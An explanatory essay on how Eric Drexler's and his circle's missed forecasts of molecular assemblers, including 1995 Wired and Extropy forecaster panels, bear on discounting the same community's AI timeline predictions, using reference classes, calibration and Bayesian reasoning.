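# Missed forecasts of molecular manufacturing and what they say about AI forecasts

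## Assemblers, forecasts and reference classes

In the 1980s and 1990s, a loose circle of engineers, programmers and writers, many of them in California, predicted machines that would build products atom by atom. They called such a machine an assembler, a programmable device of molecular size that would position reactive molecules, bond them into a structure piece by piece, and could build copies of itself. Many expected working devices by about 2015, but nobody has built one. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) still puts the field at an early stage and describes its literature as full of older, speculative papers.

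People in the same circle also predicted transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Critics argue that because the circle was wrong about when assemblers would arrive, its AI predictions should be discounted. Some discount seems reasonable, but it is hard to determine how large it should be.

### How an assembler would work

The idea comes from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book by an American engineer. Ordinary industry, in Drexler's phrase, handles atoms "in unruly herds". A chemist stirs reagents together and lets them collide. Suppose a lumpy molecule has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface and the chemist wants to replace one particular hydrogen. Stirring will seldom do it, because small molecules drifting in a liquid can't single out one site among a hundred. An assembler would choose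 the site by holding the parts:

1. It grips the unfinished structure, the workpiece.
2. Its arm takes hold of a small reactive molecule and carries it to the chosen spot.
3. It brings the two together in the right position, and a bond forms.
4. A program moves the arm to the next spot, and the cycle repeats until the structure is complete.
5. With a program that describes the assembler itself, it builds another assembler.

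Mechanosynthesis is the making of bonds by mechanically holding and moving the reacting parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that copy themselves, contrasts it with chemistry in solution. The assembler would use physical force to supply any energy a reaction needs, even where the reaction is not energetically favourable. The survey also reprints a description of the assembler as a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads a tape and triggers the arm's motions, while conveyors bring in fresh molecules.

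Drexler argued from biology that this could work. Enzymes already hold molecules together so that they bond, and ribosomes build proteins by following instructions on a strand of RNA. Engineers would first design new proteins, then use protein machines to build machines from tougher materials. Drexler concluded from this that assemblers "definitely are feasible", but not that they could build everything that could exist.

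The copying matters because one device working alone would be far too slow to build a large object. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short investigation by a grant-making organisation, reproduces the performance figures from Drexler's 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and a system of them would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or about three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so one device adding a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 trillion years. Finishing in three hours would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. Nobody could make that many one at a time, but a single self-copying device could reach that number in about 52 doublings. *Nanosystems* describes production systems that double in under 10,000 seconds, so this would happen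 within about six days.

Molecular manufacturing means making products of any size with assemblers or similar machines. The definition includes similar machines because Drexler's design changed. According to the Foresight Institute's own history, he moved from swarms of microscopic assemblers to a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven, which would turn pure industrial chemicals into finished goods.

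Most scientists now use "nanotechnology" to mean something broader than molecular manufacturing. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme, defines it as the understanding and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres. Nanotechnology in this sense has produced carbon nanotubes, DNA folded into designed shapes, and the scanning tunnelling microscope, which IBM researchers used in 1990 to spell the company's name with single xenon atoms. The initiative received more than $1.5 billion in the 2015 federal budget, yet Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort towards molecular manufacturing. The success of nanomaterials therefore doesn't show that the forecasts about assemblers were right.

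### The circle

Drexler came to molecular machines from the space-settlement movement. The historian W. Patrick McCray traces who joined him in *California Dreamin'* (2012). Drexler and Christine Peterson, then married, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto in 1986 to promote the new technology and prepare for its dangers. They first recruited space enthusiasts, then Silicon Valley programmers and believers in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Software entrepreneurs gave money. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, supervised Drexler's doctorate and sat on Foresight's board. The officials who designed the federal nanotechnology programme in the late 1990s largely ignored Drexler's work.

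AI was part of the programme from the beginning. The Foresight Institute's two central concerns are molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence. Its blog opened in May 2000 with news of a paper on "Coding a Transhuman AI" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the danger from AI. Yudkowsky also posted to the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group of the 1990s whose members discussed nanotechnology and AI together, as did Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler later worked at Bostrom's institute alongside Nick Beckstead, who prepared Open Philanthropy's investigation and disclosed the connection in it.

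The phrase "the same communities" is fair if it means little more than that these people read one another, met at the same events and sometimes shared an employer. Drexler's errors are evidence about his own judgement, weaker evidence about Bostrom's, and almost no evidence about that of a machine-learning professor who never read *Engines of Creation*.

### Judging a forecast by its relatives

Suppose a town wants a new library. The architect adds up the costs of foundations, steel, fittings and labour, and gets £10 million. This is an inside view, an estimate made from the details of the case. An outside view starts from how similar projects turned out. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) compared budgets with final costs for 11,011 projects of 23 types in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*. The 186 buildings among them cost on average 58% more than planned, which would put the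 library at £15.8 million.

Those 186 buildings are the reference class, the set of past cases with which the forecaster groups the new one. A base rate is the share of the class that turned out a given way, such as the 28% of buildings that ran over by more than half. The average overrun was 58% because a minority of very expensive failures pulled it up, so a forecaster who knew only the average would overestimate the overrun of a typical library.

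The method goes back to *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky for the US Defense Department's research agency. They called the two approaches "internal" and "external"; the terms "inside" and "outside" came later. They explained the optimism of inside views partly by probability. A building finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. If ten independent hitches each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 40%. People planning a project rarely take this into account. Drexler's case for the assembler also depends on a series of things going right. *Engines of Creation* concedes that the path has many steps and argues that each will bring the next within reach.

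In the 1970s, a team that Kahneman had assembled to write a school textbook in Israel guessed that it needed about two more years. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls asking the team's curriculum expert how comparable groups had fared. The expert replied that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, though the expert's own guess a few minutes earlier had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The book took eight years, and no school used it. Kahneman calls the accuracy of that outside view a fluke, and defends the method on the more general grounds that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies. The 40% is more useful for thinking about assemblers, because it shows that a class of past projects can include some that never lead to a product.

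Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a procedure for public works. The planner picks a class of past projects, works out the spread of their outcomes, and places the new project in that spread. Its first practical use was in 2004, on a proposed Edinburgh tram line. The promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million, or about £320 million with a 25% allowance for surprises. Reviewers from the engineering firm Arup instead used the record of past rail projects. They found that the budget would have to be £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance. For the scheme the city went on to build, the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) gives a 2007 estimate of £498.1 million, a final cost of £776 million and a delay of three years. The overrun was 56%, almost exactly the 57% that the 80% standard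 would have added to the base cost. The match is partly luck, because the 57% excludes inflation and the tram's figures include it, and because the line that opened in 2014 was shorter than the one planned.

Kahneman and Tversky recommend a forecast between the inside and outside views, closer to the class average the less predictable the outcome. This can be written as forecast = m + r(x − m), where m is the class average, x is the inside estimate, and r runs from 0 (such estimates have had no predictive value in the past) to 1 (they have been perfect). For the library, m is an overrun of 58% and the architect's x is zero. If r is 0.3, the forecast is an overrun of about 41%, or £14.1 million. A discount on someone's AI dates works the same way, and most of the dispute about its size is about which m and r to use.

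Both are hard to fix for a technology that has no predecessors. The choice of class matters even among construction projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found average overruns of 1% for solar farms and 233% for nuclear waste stores. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a question with little or no relevant record. They suggested comparing planners' errors in such cases. The costs of developing two unrelated products may not be comparable, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets can be compared, since those reflect how realistic planners are. The argument from nanotechnology takes the same approach. Transformative AI has no past arrivals to consult, so the critics consult past forecasts by the people now forecasting it. The choice of that class is the most contested step in the argument.

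Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the events happen. An architect who is 80% sure of keeping to each of fifty budgets, and keeps to forty of them, is well calibrated despite the ten overruns. By this standard, the lack of assemblers in 2015 counts much more against a forecaster who gave them a 95% chance by that year than against one who gave them 30%. Nobody can score a forecast that gives only a date without first deciding how sure the forecaster was.

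### Four different claims

A forecast about a new technology usually combines claims about whether it is possible, when and how suddenly it will arrive, and what effects it will have. Open Philanthropy assessed these claims separately for molecular manufacturing and reached quite different conclusions on each.

It found no scientific consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was possible. A 2006 report by the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not treat them as a reliable guide to what future systems could do. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought that a decade might be enough to develop the technology, given substantial investment and agreement on the route; the other three people interviewed thought it would take longer. All five thought its arrival was very unlikely to seem sudden,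 at least to anyone following the field closely, unless a government did the work in secret. The main worry about its effects was cheap mass production of new weapons, which Drexler and Phoenix ranked well above "grey goo", the scenario in which self-copying machines consume the Earth's resources.

A missed date refutes the claim about timing but not the other three claims, though it somewhat weakens the claim of possibility, because an impossible machine would also have failed to arrive. Someone in 1986 might have thought there was a 50% chance that assemblers were possible and, if they were, a 40% chance of having one by 2015. When 2015 passes without an assembler, that person's probability that assemblers are possible should fall from 50% to 37.5%. Had the person been 90% sure of the date, it should fall to 9%. A miss therefore counts more against possibility when the forecaster was confident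 of the date, although the forecaster can always reply that the physics was right but the timetable was wrong, or that the money never came. The reply about money has some force where the forecast named funding as a condition, as Drexler's and Phoenix's did in 2015, and much less where the forecaster gave a date without conditions.

Predictions about AI combine the same kinds of claims. Someone may hold that machines can match human thinking, that they will do so by a certain year, that the last stretch will take months rather than decades, and that the result may be disastrous. The absence of assemblers bears most directly on the claim about the year. It doesn't test how well the circle foresees a technology's effects, since no assembler exists to have them.

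## Drexler's dates for the assembler

*Engines of Creation* gives no date for the assembler, though later readers often take it to have forecast one within thirty years, by 2016. Drexler wrote that assemblers would take years to emerge and that their emergence "seems almost inevitable". The easiest way to infer a date is from a passage about medicine. Drexler imagines someone who is thirty in the mid-1980s and expects the medicine of 2010, 2020 and 2030 to keep that person alive into the 2040s or 2050s, when machines that repair cells might reverse ageing. Building those machines would require assemblers, so assemblers would have to come first, perhaps well before. Thirty years is therefore a fair guess at what he expected. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) puts his forecast at "a few decades", which is closer to what he wrote.

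### Predicting and projecting

Drexler explains his caution in the book's third chapter, "Predicting and Projecting". He argues that nobody can predict what scientists will discover, because knowing a discovery in advance would mean having already made it. But where engineering rests on known science, an engineer can work out what a machine would do long before anyone has the tools to make it. The engineer still can't work out when the machine will exist. Drexler gives the example of the space shuttle, which engineers knew was possible, but their forecasts missed its first launch by years and its cost by billions of dollars.

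Drexler later called this kind of study "exploratory engineering". In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Drexler's description of it as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law" rather than the consequences of what people do. Drexler's model was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who showed on paper that rockets could leave the Earth. Tsiolkovsky published the key calculation in 1903, and the first satellite reached orbit 54 years later, in 1957. He was right about rockets, but he could not have used his equation to predict when one would reach orbit.

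The chapter does make one real prediction, that whatever physics allows will sooner or later be built. Drexler argues that companies and governments compete, so a technology that promises wealth or military power is almost impossible to stop. In *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* (1985), a talk he gave to a life-extension conference while finishing the book, he called the technology's arrival inevitable unless a worldwide catastrophe or a totalitarian state prevented it. This is a claim about people that no calculation about molecules supports, yet it makes the whole forecast seem as solid as the physics. Drexler was sure that assemblers could exist and nearly as sure that someone would build them, but he said he was unsure when.

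### The dated statements

Drexler gave his most explicit timetable in 1992, when Eisenhart (1992), in *Nanotechnology*, an interview for the computer magazine MicroTimes, asked whether a molecular industry was two, five or twenty years away. He replied that it is much easier to calculate how a molecule will behave than to estimate what a world full of researchers will do. Then he gave a schedule anyway:

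1. Researchers build a crude molecular manipulator in a few months.
2. They turn it into a capable tool over about five years, and use it to make machines with around a hundred moving parts.
3. Those machines do molecular construction themselves, and a "multi-year" effort leads to products in visible quantities.
4. Another five years, with large sums of money by then, brings advanced molecular manufacturing.

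Drexler put the total at fifteen years, or about 2007, but added that he "wouldn't place any great confidence on that number". That total implies that the third stage would also take about five years. He had explained earlier in the interview that a machine with a hundred moving parts could build more of its own kind, so his timeline implies something close to an assembler by about 1998 and a mature technology by about 2007.

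This schedule depends on several stages succeeding in sequence, so adding up plausible durations tends to give too short a total. A quick stage can make up for a slow one, but no stage can finish more than five years early, while any of them can run decades late or never finish.

The year 2015 comes from what Drexler wrote for a 1993 Wired feature on technological wonders, preserved in a database at Elon University: "Trends in miniaturization point to remarkable results around 2015". The results were molecule-sized computing devices that would switch with about as much energy as a molecular vibration, so that a million of the day's supercomputers could fit in a pocket. He did not mention assemblers, but he said detailed studies showed how to build the devices from molecules, so a reader could reasonably infer that molecular manufacturing would have arrived too.

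This forecast is easier to score than most because it is about computers. Drexler was not far off on transistors, since the thinnest parts of those on sale in 2015 were under ten nanometres wide, roughly the size of a large protein. He was much further off on supercomputers. The fastest machine of mid-1993 did about 60 billion arithmetic operations a second. The graphics chip in a good phone of 2015 did a few hundred billion, at lower precision, which made it equivalent to a handful of 1993 supercomputers rather than a million.

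Drexler's later public statements contain fewer dates, apart from his answers to panels run by Wired and Extropy in 1995. In 1998 the magazine Cryonics published the first part of an interview in which he compared the ability to put any molecule where one wants it to the far side of a "technology mountain". He said getting there would take a lot of work but no fundamental breakthrough in chemistry, physics or computer-aided design. When the interviewer asked whether new ideas had changed the expected time to reviving frozen patients, Drexler said they hadn't, but he didn't say what the expected time was. According to MIT Technology Review, he said at the Foresight Institute's conference that November that "there is no controversy" about who was right. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides told MIT Technology Review that enthusiasm for most of these ideas had, if anything, fallen as expertise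 in making small structures grew.

In his letter in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), the book's twentieth-anniversary edition, Drexler again gives no year. He explains that he gave up the tiny self-copying assembler because it was needlessly complicated.

| Year said | Event | Date given | Strength of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 (Drexler) | Automated engineering starts to shorten design times | About 2005, plus or minus 10 years | "probably" |
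| 1986 (*Engines of Creation*) | Assemblers | None; a few decades implied | "almost inevitable" |
| 1992 (Eisenhart) | Advanced molecular manufacturing | About 2007 | No "great confidence" in the number |
| 1993 (Elon University) | Computing devices of molecular size | Around 2015 | Trends "point to" it |
| 1998 (Cryonics) | Molecular manufacturing | None | "we're going to get there", barring catastrophe |
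| 2006 (Drexler) | Desktop factories and their large-scale uses | None | "may arrive sooner than most would expect" |

How bad the 1992 miss was depends on what Drexler meant by having no great confidence. Suppose he thought the work was equally likely to take more or less than 15 years, and was 80% sure it would take between 5 and 45. A log-normal curve, which treats errors by the same factor in either direction alike, then gives a 17% chance of a wait longer than the 34 years that have now passed, so the miss would not be very embarrassing. If he had kept the same midpoint but been 80% sure of a wait between 10 and 22.5 years, the chance would be about 0.5%, and the miss would be serious. Drexler stated no probabilities, so both readings are reconstructions, but his disclaimer fits the first much better.

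Drexler's disclaimer makes him a weaker example for the critics than they tend to assume, but it doesn't fully excuse the forecast. Even with no confidence in his estimate of fifteen years, he could have chosen a larger number.

### Why he expected it soon

Drexler first proposed to reach the assembler by designing proteins. In 1981, when many scientists thought it impossible to design a new protein, he published a paper arguing that engineers could do it. A protein is a long floppy chain that folds into a shape, and nobody could calculate which shape a natural chain would take. Drexler argued that designers don't need to, because they can choose a chain that folds in an obvious way. Natural chains are very hard to predict because natural selection requires only that a protein fold correctly in the cell, so random mutations accumulate until the chain barely folds correctly.

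A modest increase in the energy gap favouring the right fold over a wrong one makes the wrong one much rarer, because its odds fall exponentially as the gap grows. With a gap of ten units of thermal energy, the wrong fold turns up about once in 22,000 times, and with a gap of twenty, about once in 485 million.

In the 1985 talk, Drexler cited a researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech who thought that designing proteins from scratch might take ten to fifteen years, perhaps less. William DeGrado's group at DuPont did it in 1988. Reaching the first milestone early must have made the rest of the timetable look conservative, but the next step did not follow. He complained to Eisenhart that the biologists and chemists doing the work wanted to understand natural proteins, and that hardly anyone was making parts for larger systems.

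The second route was the scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a needle over a surface with a precision finer than an atom's width. IBM researchers in Zurich announced it in 1982. Drexler immediately saw that it might be a shortcut to assemblers, but he said nothing because he thought the technology dangerous and wanted people to have more time to prepare. He told his 1985 audience that he argued from proteins because he could defend each point of that case, whereas the way from the microscope to an assembler wasn't obvious. So he chose the protein route for his book because it was persuasive, not necessarily because he thought it was the fastest.

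By 1992 Drexler had changed his emphasis. The fifteen-year schedule starts from the atomic force microscope, a relative of the tunnelling microscope that feels a surface with a fine tip. He compared the existing instrument to a robot arm that ends in a rough rock. Attaching a fragment of an antibody, a protein that grips one particular kind of molecule, would give the arm a hand. He expected the work to go quickly because a failed experiment would take only about a day and the equipment would cost about as much as a high-end computer workstation. He also expected the work to pay for itself, with sales at each stage helping to fund the next. The improved microscope would sell to drug companies, and the next product might be a molecular device that read the sequence of a DNA strand as it passed through.

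Drexler also expected computers to speed up molecular engineering. In 1985 he predicted that machines would take over much of engineering design in "around 20 years, plus or minus 10", and that decades of development would then take a fraction of the time. He thought that by the time medicine had machines for repairing cells, automated engineers would work about a million times faster than human ones. By 2015, the end of his range, development times had not fallen so sharply.

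Drexler's expectations about nanotechnology depended in part on his expectations about AI. If he expected AI too early, he would have expected the assembler too early for the same reason. Anyone using the assembler to test the same people's AI forecasts would then be counting one mistake twice if they treated the two as separate failures.

Finally, Drexler expected governments to start a crash programme. He thought the military consequences of assemblers would be greater than those of nuclear weapons, and he told the 1985 audience that there would at some point be "an effort as urgent as the Manhattan Project". Japan looked like the early mover. In 1985 he cited a press report of a $30 million Japanese programme in molecular electronics, and by 1992 the Japanese trade ministry had promised $185 million for nanotechnology. Those were respectable research budgets, but the Manhattan Project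 cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars, and no crash programme for assemblers ever came.

In 1992 Drexler described a path to the assembler with a payoff at every step. But in 1998 he told Cryonics magazine that the structure of the research community left almost no connection between long-term goals and what people did in the laboratory, and that the incentives were "all wrong". If he was right, competition was not pushing anyone towards the assembler, and the argument that its arrival was inevitable had lost its main support. Drexler did not draw that conclusion, and in the same interview he still expected the assembler to be built.

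### What *Nanosystems* added

Drexler spent four and a half years on *Nanosystems* (1992), a textbook for readers trained in physics, chemistry, engineering or computer science. It gave a detailed design for a factory in place of the earlier box with a stubby arm. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* summarises the design. Small organic molecules enter in solution, and a first set of mechanisms sorts and orients them. Mill-like machines join them into small parts. Larger machines with arms then join the small parts into bigger ones, and so on through ten stages, until they have made a finished object about 20 centimetres across.

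A gas-tight wall around the working parts keeps out stray molecules. Every molecule inside is held firmly and can only vibrate a little around its place, and the designer has to keep the vibration small enough that the molecule still ends up where it should. Drexler and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle also designed components, including bearings and a planetary gear of molecular size, and tested them with the simulation software that chemists use. Drexler acknowledged that nobody could make any of these with anything like the tools of 1992.

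All this strengthened the case that such a factory could work, but gave little indication of when. The calculations are mostly about the finished factory, while most of the development time would go into the first crude steps towards it. Drexler himself pointed out that the finished factory is easier to analyse than those steps. He compared it to electronics, where digital logic is simple and the behaviour of a real transistor is messy. In the factory, everything is clean and each part is where the designer put it, whereas the early steps take place in a liquid full of stray molecules, with a clumsy tool and reactions that may go wrong.

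Suppose someone in 1986 gave assemblers a 50% chance of being possible and a 20% chance of arriving by 2015, which implies a 40% chance of arrival if they are possible. This person then read *Nanosystems* and raised the first figure to 90%. The book gave no reason to change the 40%, so the chance of arrival by 2015 rises to 36%. When 2015 passes without an assembler, the reader's belief that assemblers are possible should fall only to 84%. Good calculations about what can eventually be built make a missed date less damaging to a forecaster's physics, but they don't make the date more reliable.

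Drexler welcomed the National Academy of Sciences' cautious 2006 report as the first competent review of his work in twenty years. By then he had also argued publicly with the chemist Richard Smalley over whether the chemistry could work at all.

### What he got right

The 1981 argument about proteins has held up well. By 2006 a laboratory could design and make a new protein in weeks, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer. The DNA reader also exists, in the form of nanopore sequencers, which pass a single strand through a protein pore and read it from changes in an electric current. Their makers adapt the pores from bacteria, though, and the sequencers don't use an antibody on the end of a microscope.

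*Engines of Creation* also has a chapter on hypertext publishing, a worldwide system of linked documents in which readers could jump from a claim to the criticism of it. The World Wide Web opened to the public five years later. This was a good forecast, though it did not look very far ahead, since Ted Nelson had coined the word "hypertext" in the 1960s and programmers were already trying to build such a system. Drexler was too hopeful in expecting the system to improve public judgement by showing readers the best criticism of whatever they were reading. In the 2006 letter he conceded that the Web lacked this, and that it presented "knowledge and nonsense almost as equals".

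These successes involved new proteins, DNA sequences and linked documents, which people already had a reason to want and which were useful in a crude early form. The assembler needed a long run of intermediate tools that few people wanted for their own sake, although Drexler had expected those tools to sell.

His reluctance to give dates agrees with the principle he set out in 1986, but it also means that much of what he has said since the mid-1990s cannot be proved wrong. Another year without an assembler doesn't contradict "we're going to get there". The exception is the conditional estimate of a decade that he gave Open Philanthropy in 2015. He had said fifteen years in 1992, so the estimate had fallen by only five years in 23. This may be because he was counting from whenever someone funds the work, or because he had underestimated the difficulty from the start. We can't tell which from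 his dates alone.

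## Two panels of forecasters polled in 1995

Drexler's dates were too early, but that counts against his judgement in particular only if other informed people expected a longer wait. In 1995, two magazines asked groups of forecasters for similar predictions. Wired's panel included both laboratory scientists and advocates of molecular manufacturing, which allows a rough comparison of those two groups. Extropy, the Extropians' magazine, polled people who were nearly all in Drexler's circle or close to it.

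### Five experts in Wired

In August 1995, Wired printed five experts' dates for the first molecular assembler.

| Forecaster | Position in 1995 | Date given | Expected wait | Years overdue at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Birge | Chemist, Syracuse University | 2005 | 10 years | 21 |
| Donald Brenner | Materials scientist, North Carolina State University | 2025 | 30 years | 1 |
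| Eric Drexler | Foresight Institute | 2015 | 20 years | 11 |
| J. Storrs Hall | Computer scientist, Rutgers University | 2010 | 15 years | 16 |
| Richard Smalley | Chemist, Rice University | 2000 | 5 years | 26 |
| Mean | | 2011 | 16 years | 15 |

All five were too early, Brenner only just. Drexler, whom critics usually treat as the extreme case, gave the second-latest date.

Hall belongs with Drexler among the advocates. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine, lists six articles by him, including a review of *Nanosystems* and a two-part piece on "utility fog", a proposed swarm of tiny robots that would link arms to form any object their owner wanted. Drexler and Hall's dates for the assembler average 2012.5 and the other three panelists' average 2010, so the advocates did not expect it any earlier than the rest of the panel.

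With only five people, the panel is very weak evidence that advocates were more cautious than scientists. Of the ten possible pairs of panelists, five have an average date of 2012.5 or later, so a pair chosen at random would look at least as cautious as the advocates half the time. The result also depends on individual panelists. Without Birge, the two groups tie at 2012.5, and without Smalley, the scientists' average rises to 2015 and the advocates become the more optimistic group. At most, the panel makes it unlikely that scientists of the sort Wired consulted typically expected a wait of sixty or eighty years, because three such scientists would then probably not have answered 2000, 2005 and 2025.

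There are good reasons to leave Smalley out. He gave the earliest date of the five, but in *Scientific American* in September 2001 he argued that assemblers of Drexler's kind were physically impossible. According to *Drexler Smalley Debate*, his conception of nanotechnology excluded them. He may have changed his mind after 1995, or his answer that year may not have been a forecast of the assembler at all. He may have been thinking of a less ambitious machine, such as a better version of the microscope IBM had already used to move xenon atoms, for which five years would have been a reasonable estimate.

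The same doubt applies to Drexler's answer. His 1992 schedule implied something close to an assembler by about 1998, seventeen years before the date he gave Wired. Either he had become much more cautious in three years, or he was thinking of a crude machine in 1992 and a mature one in 1995. If the five forecasters had different machines in mind, the average of their dates means little.

The three scientists were also not complete outsiders. Birge had written a chapter for the book that came out of the Foresight Institute's first conference, and Brenner, whose equations for simulating carbon and hydrogen were useful to designers of molecular machines, won a Foresight prize in 2002. Even Smalley later told Drexler that *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in nanotechnology. If all five forecasters drew on the same few arguments, their misses count as closer to one miss than to five.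 Suppose each forecaster thought the assembler equally likely to come before or after the date given. If the five were independent, all their dates would be too early in only about one panel in 32, but if they shared a single line of reasoning, this would happen about half the time.

Another problem is that the panel's dates leave out anyone, such as a skeptical chemist, who thought the assembler impossible and so had no year to give. An average of years can't include such people, but a median can if "never" counts as the latest possible answer. The median of the five dates is 2010. Adding two people who answered "never" would move it to 2015, and adding four would move it to 2025. If five were added, half the panel would expect no assembler.

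Such people were probably not rare. In *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, a 1997 article for the Los Angeles Times, Pescovitz wrote that the images associated with nanotechnology seem "a little preposterous even to the most optimistic technophiles" and that practical applications were still scarce. Pescovitz was a contributing editor at Wired and a co-author of *Reality Check* (1996), a book from the magazine's publishing arm, and had no obvious reason to be hostile to nanotechnology.

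The panel still helps show whose forecasts the assembler's failure should discredit. If scientists who worked on molecules for a living were as optimistic as the advocates, the mistake was not peculiar to Drexler's friends, and people may make it about any technology close to their own work. It would then be just as appropriate to discount the AI dates of a machine-learning professor who has never heard of the Extropians as to discount Yudkowsky's. But the scientists may have given early dates because they had picked up Drexler's ideas, or because Wired chose people who took assemblers seriously. In that case the mistake belongs to Drexler's circle and its admirers, and it gives no reason to discount the professor's dates. Five dates can't settle which explanation is right, but they do count against the idea that the visionaries were reckless and the laboratory scientists knew better.

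### Seven futurists in Extropy

Max More, a philosopher, founded and edited Extropy, which according to Reboil ran to 17 issues. The fifteenth had a feature called "Future Forecasts". The Monetary Future's *Introduction to Digital Cash* (2009), a blog post about another article in the same issue, dates it to the second and third quarters of 1995. Besides Drexler and More, the contributors were:

- Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction novelist
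- Stephen Bridge, who ran the cryonics organisation Alcor
- FM-2030, a futurist born in 1930 who took that name in the hope of celebrating his hundredth birthday, and who died in 2000
- Mark Miller, a programmer who had worked on Xanadu, an early hypertext project
- Nick Szabo, a programmer who later designed a forerunner of Bitcoin

The forecasters estimated when various technologies would arrive. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) announced a retrospective on their answers and mentioned two of the items, indefinite biological lifespans and "reproducing asteroid eaters", which would presumably mine asteroids for material to copy themselves. Drexler came last of the seven in Tabarrok's grading.

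A critic later summarized what Drexler had expected by 2026: complete assemblers, the revival of people frozen after death, minds uploaded to computers, and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. None of this has happened. The critic may have misreported the last item, because the nearest other star is 4.2 light years away. If the assembler had arrived in 2015, as Drexler told Wired it would, and a ship had left the same day, it would have had to travel at nearly 40% of the speed of light to arrive by 2026, with no time left to build an economy. A forecast about industry away from the Earth would be more typical of Drexler.

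The four misses are not independent, because the other three forecasts largely depended on the assembler. Drexler expected machines built by assemblers to repair frozen bodies. Proposals of the time for uploading often relied on molecular machines to read out the structure of the brain, and rapid growth in space would need factories that copy themselves. Suppose someone in 1995 gave the assembler a 50% chance of arriving by 2026, and gave each of the other three an 80% chance if it did and no chance if it didn't. Each of those three then has a 40% chance overall. Someone who treated the four forecasts as unrelated would put the chance of all four failing at about 11%, and would conclude that the forecaster had been badly overconfident. The correct figure is just over 50%, because the other three all fail if the assembler does. Once the assembler has failed to arrive, the other three failures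 add almost no information.

Drexler's last place suggests that he was among the most optimistic of the seven, rather than that he understood the technology least. Most of the forecast events haven't happened, and on those items the forecaster who gave the latest date scores best. Nobody could beat a forecaster who answered "never" to all of them. This isn't much of a defence of Drexler, since his critics accuse him of excessive optimism.

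He looks moderate in Wired and extreme in Extropy, which is harder to explain. The panels were different, and the six others in Extropy may have been cautious. But Wired's assembler dates covered only the first step, while the Extropy forecasts also covered what would follow. Together, his answers allow at most eleven years between the first assembler in 2015 and the revival of frozen patients in 2026. He may have been about as optimistic as other people about when the assembler would arrive, but much more optimistic about how quickly it would change everything else.

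Some AI forecasts also predict one decisive invention, followed within a few years by a rush of consequences. The assembler forecasts can't show whether consequences would follow that quickly, because the eleven years would have started with the first assembler, and no one has built one.

None of the four forecasts held against Drexler is directly about AI, though the one about uploading comes close. In "If Uploads Come First", a 1994 article in Extropy, Robin Hanson argued that engineers might copy a human brain into a computer before anyone understood intelligence well enough to write it as a program. Such copies could do jobs and be duplicated as cheaply as other software, so they would transform the economy. A forecast of uploads by 2026 was therefore in effect a forecast of transformative AI by 2026, achieved through brain scanning. Its failure is weak evidence about AI trained on data,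 which doesn't need a map of anyone's brain.

Neither panel gave odds for its dates, although Extropy had already described a better way to ask such questions. In an earlier issue, Hanson had proposed "idea futures", markets in which people would bet on disputed questions in science and technology, so that the price of a bet would show how likely the bettors thought each answer was.

The Extropy panel included no outsiders, so we can't tell from it whether the circle did worse than other people. But members of the circle gave different answers, and not all of them made Drexler's errors. A critic who wants to discount Szabo's or More's opinions about AI should look at their own answers rather than Drexler's.

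The circle still can't supply seven independent opinions. According to Tabarrok, the Extropians' online archive shows that by 1996 they had covered much of the modern discussion of AI and existential risk. AI forecasts have a similar problem. Open Philanthropy (2016) found that about 70% of the individual AI forecasts it had collected came from three categories of people, one of them a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s. If the members of such a group share an argument, a long list of their forecasts is much weaker evidence than its length suggests.

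### Whether to read Drexler on AI

Drexler now writes mostly about AI. He argues that people imagine an advanced AI as a single creature with drives of its own because every intelligence they have known evolved under pressure to survive. He says very capable AI could instead be many systems doing particular jobs, none of which needs drives of its own. When an admirer recommended his essays on AI online, a sceptical reader cited the Extropy forecasts and asked why anyone should take an interest in Drexler's predictions today, given so poor a record.

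Another participant replied that Drexler has almost entirely stopped predicting when technologies will arrive, and that people should read him to learn what is possible. The admirer agreed that dates had never been Drexler's strength, and said that Drexler had probably changed in thirty years. The admirer added that if everything on the 1995 list came true in the next thirty years, Drexler would have been wrong by a factor of two, and that this would mostly count as a success.

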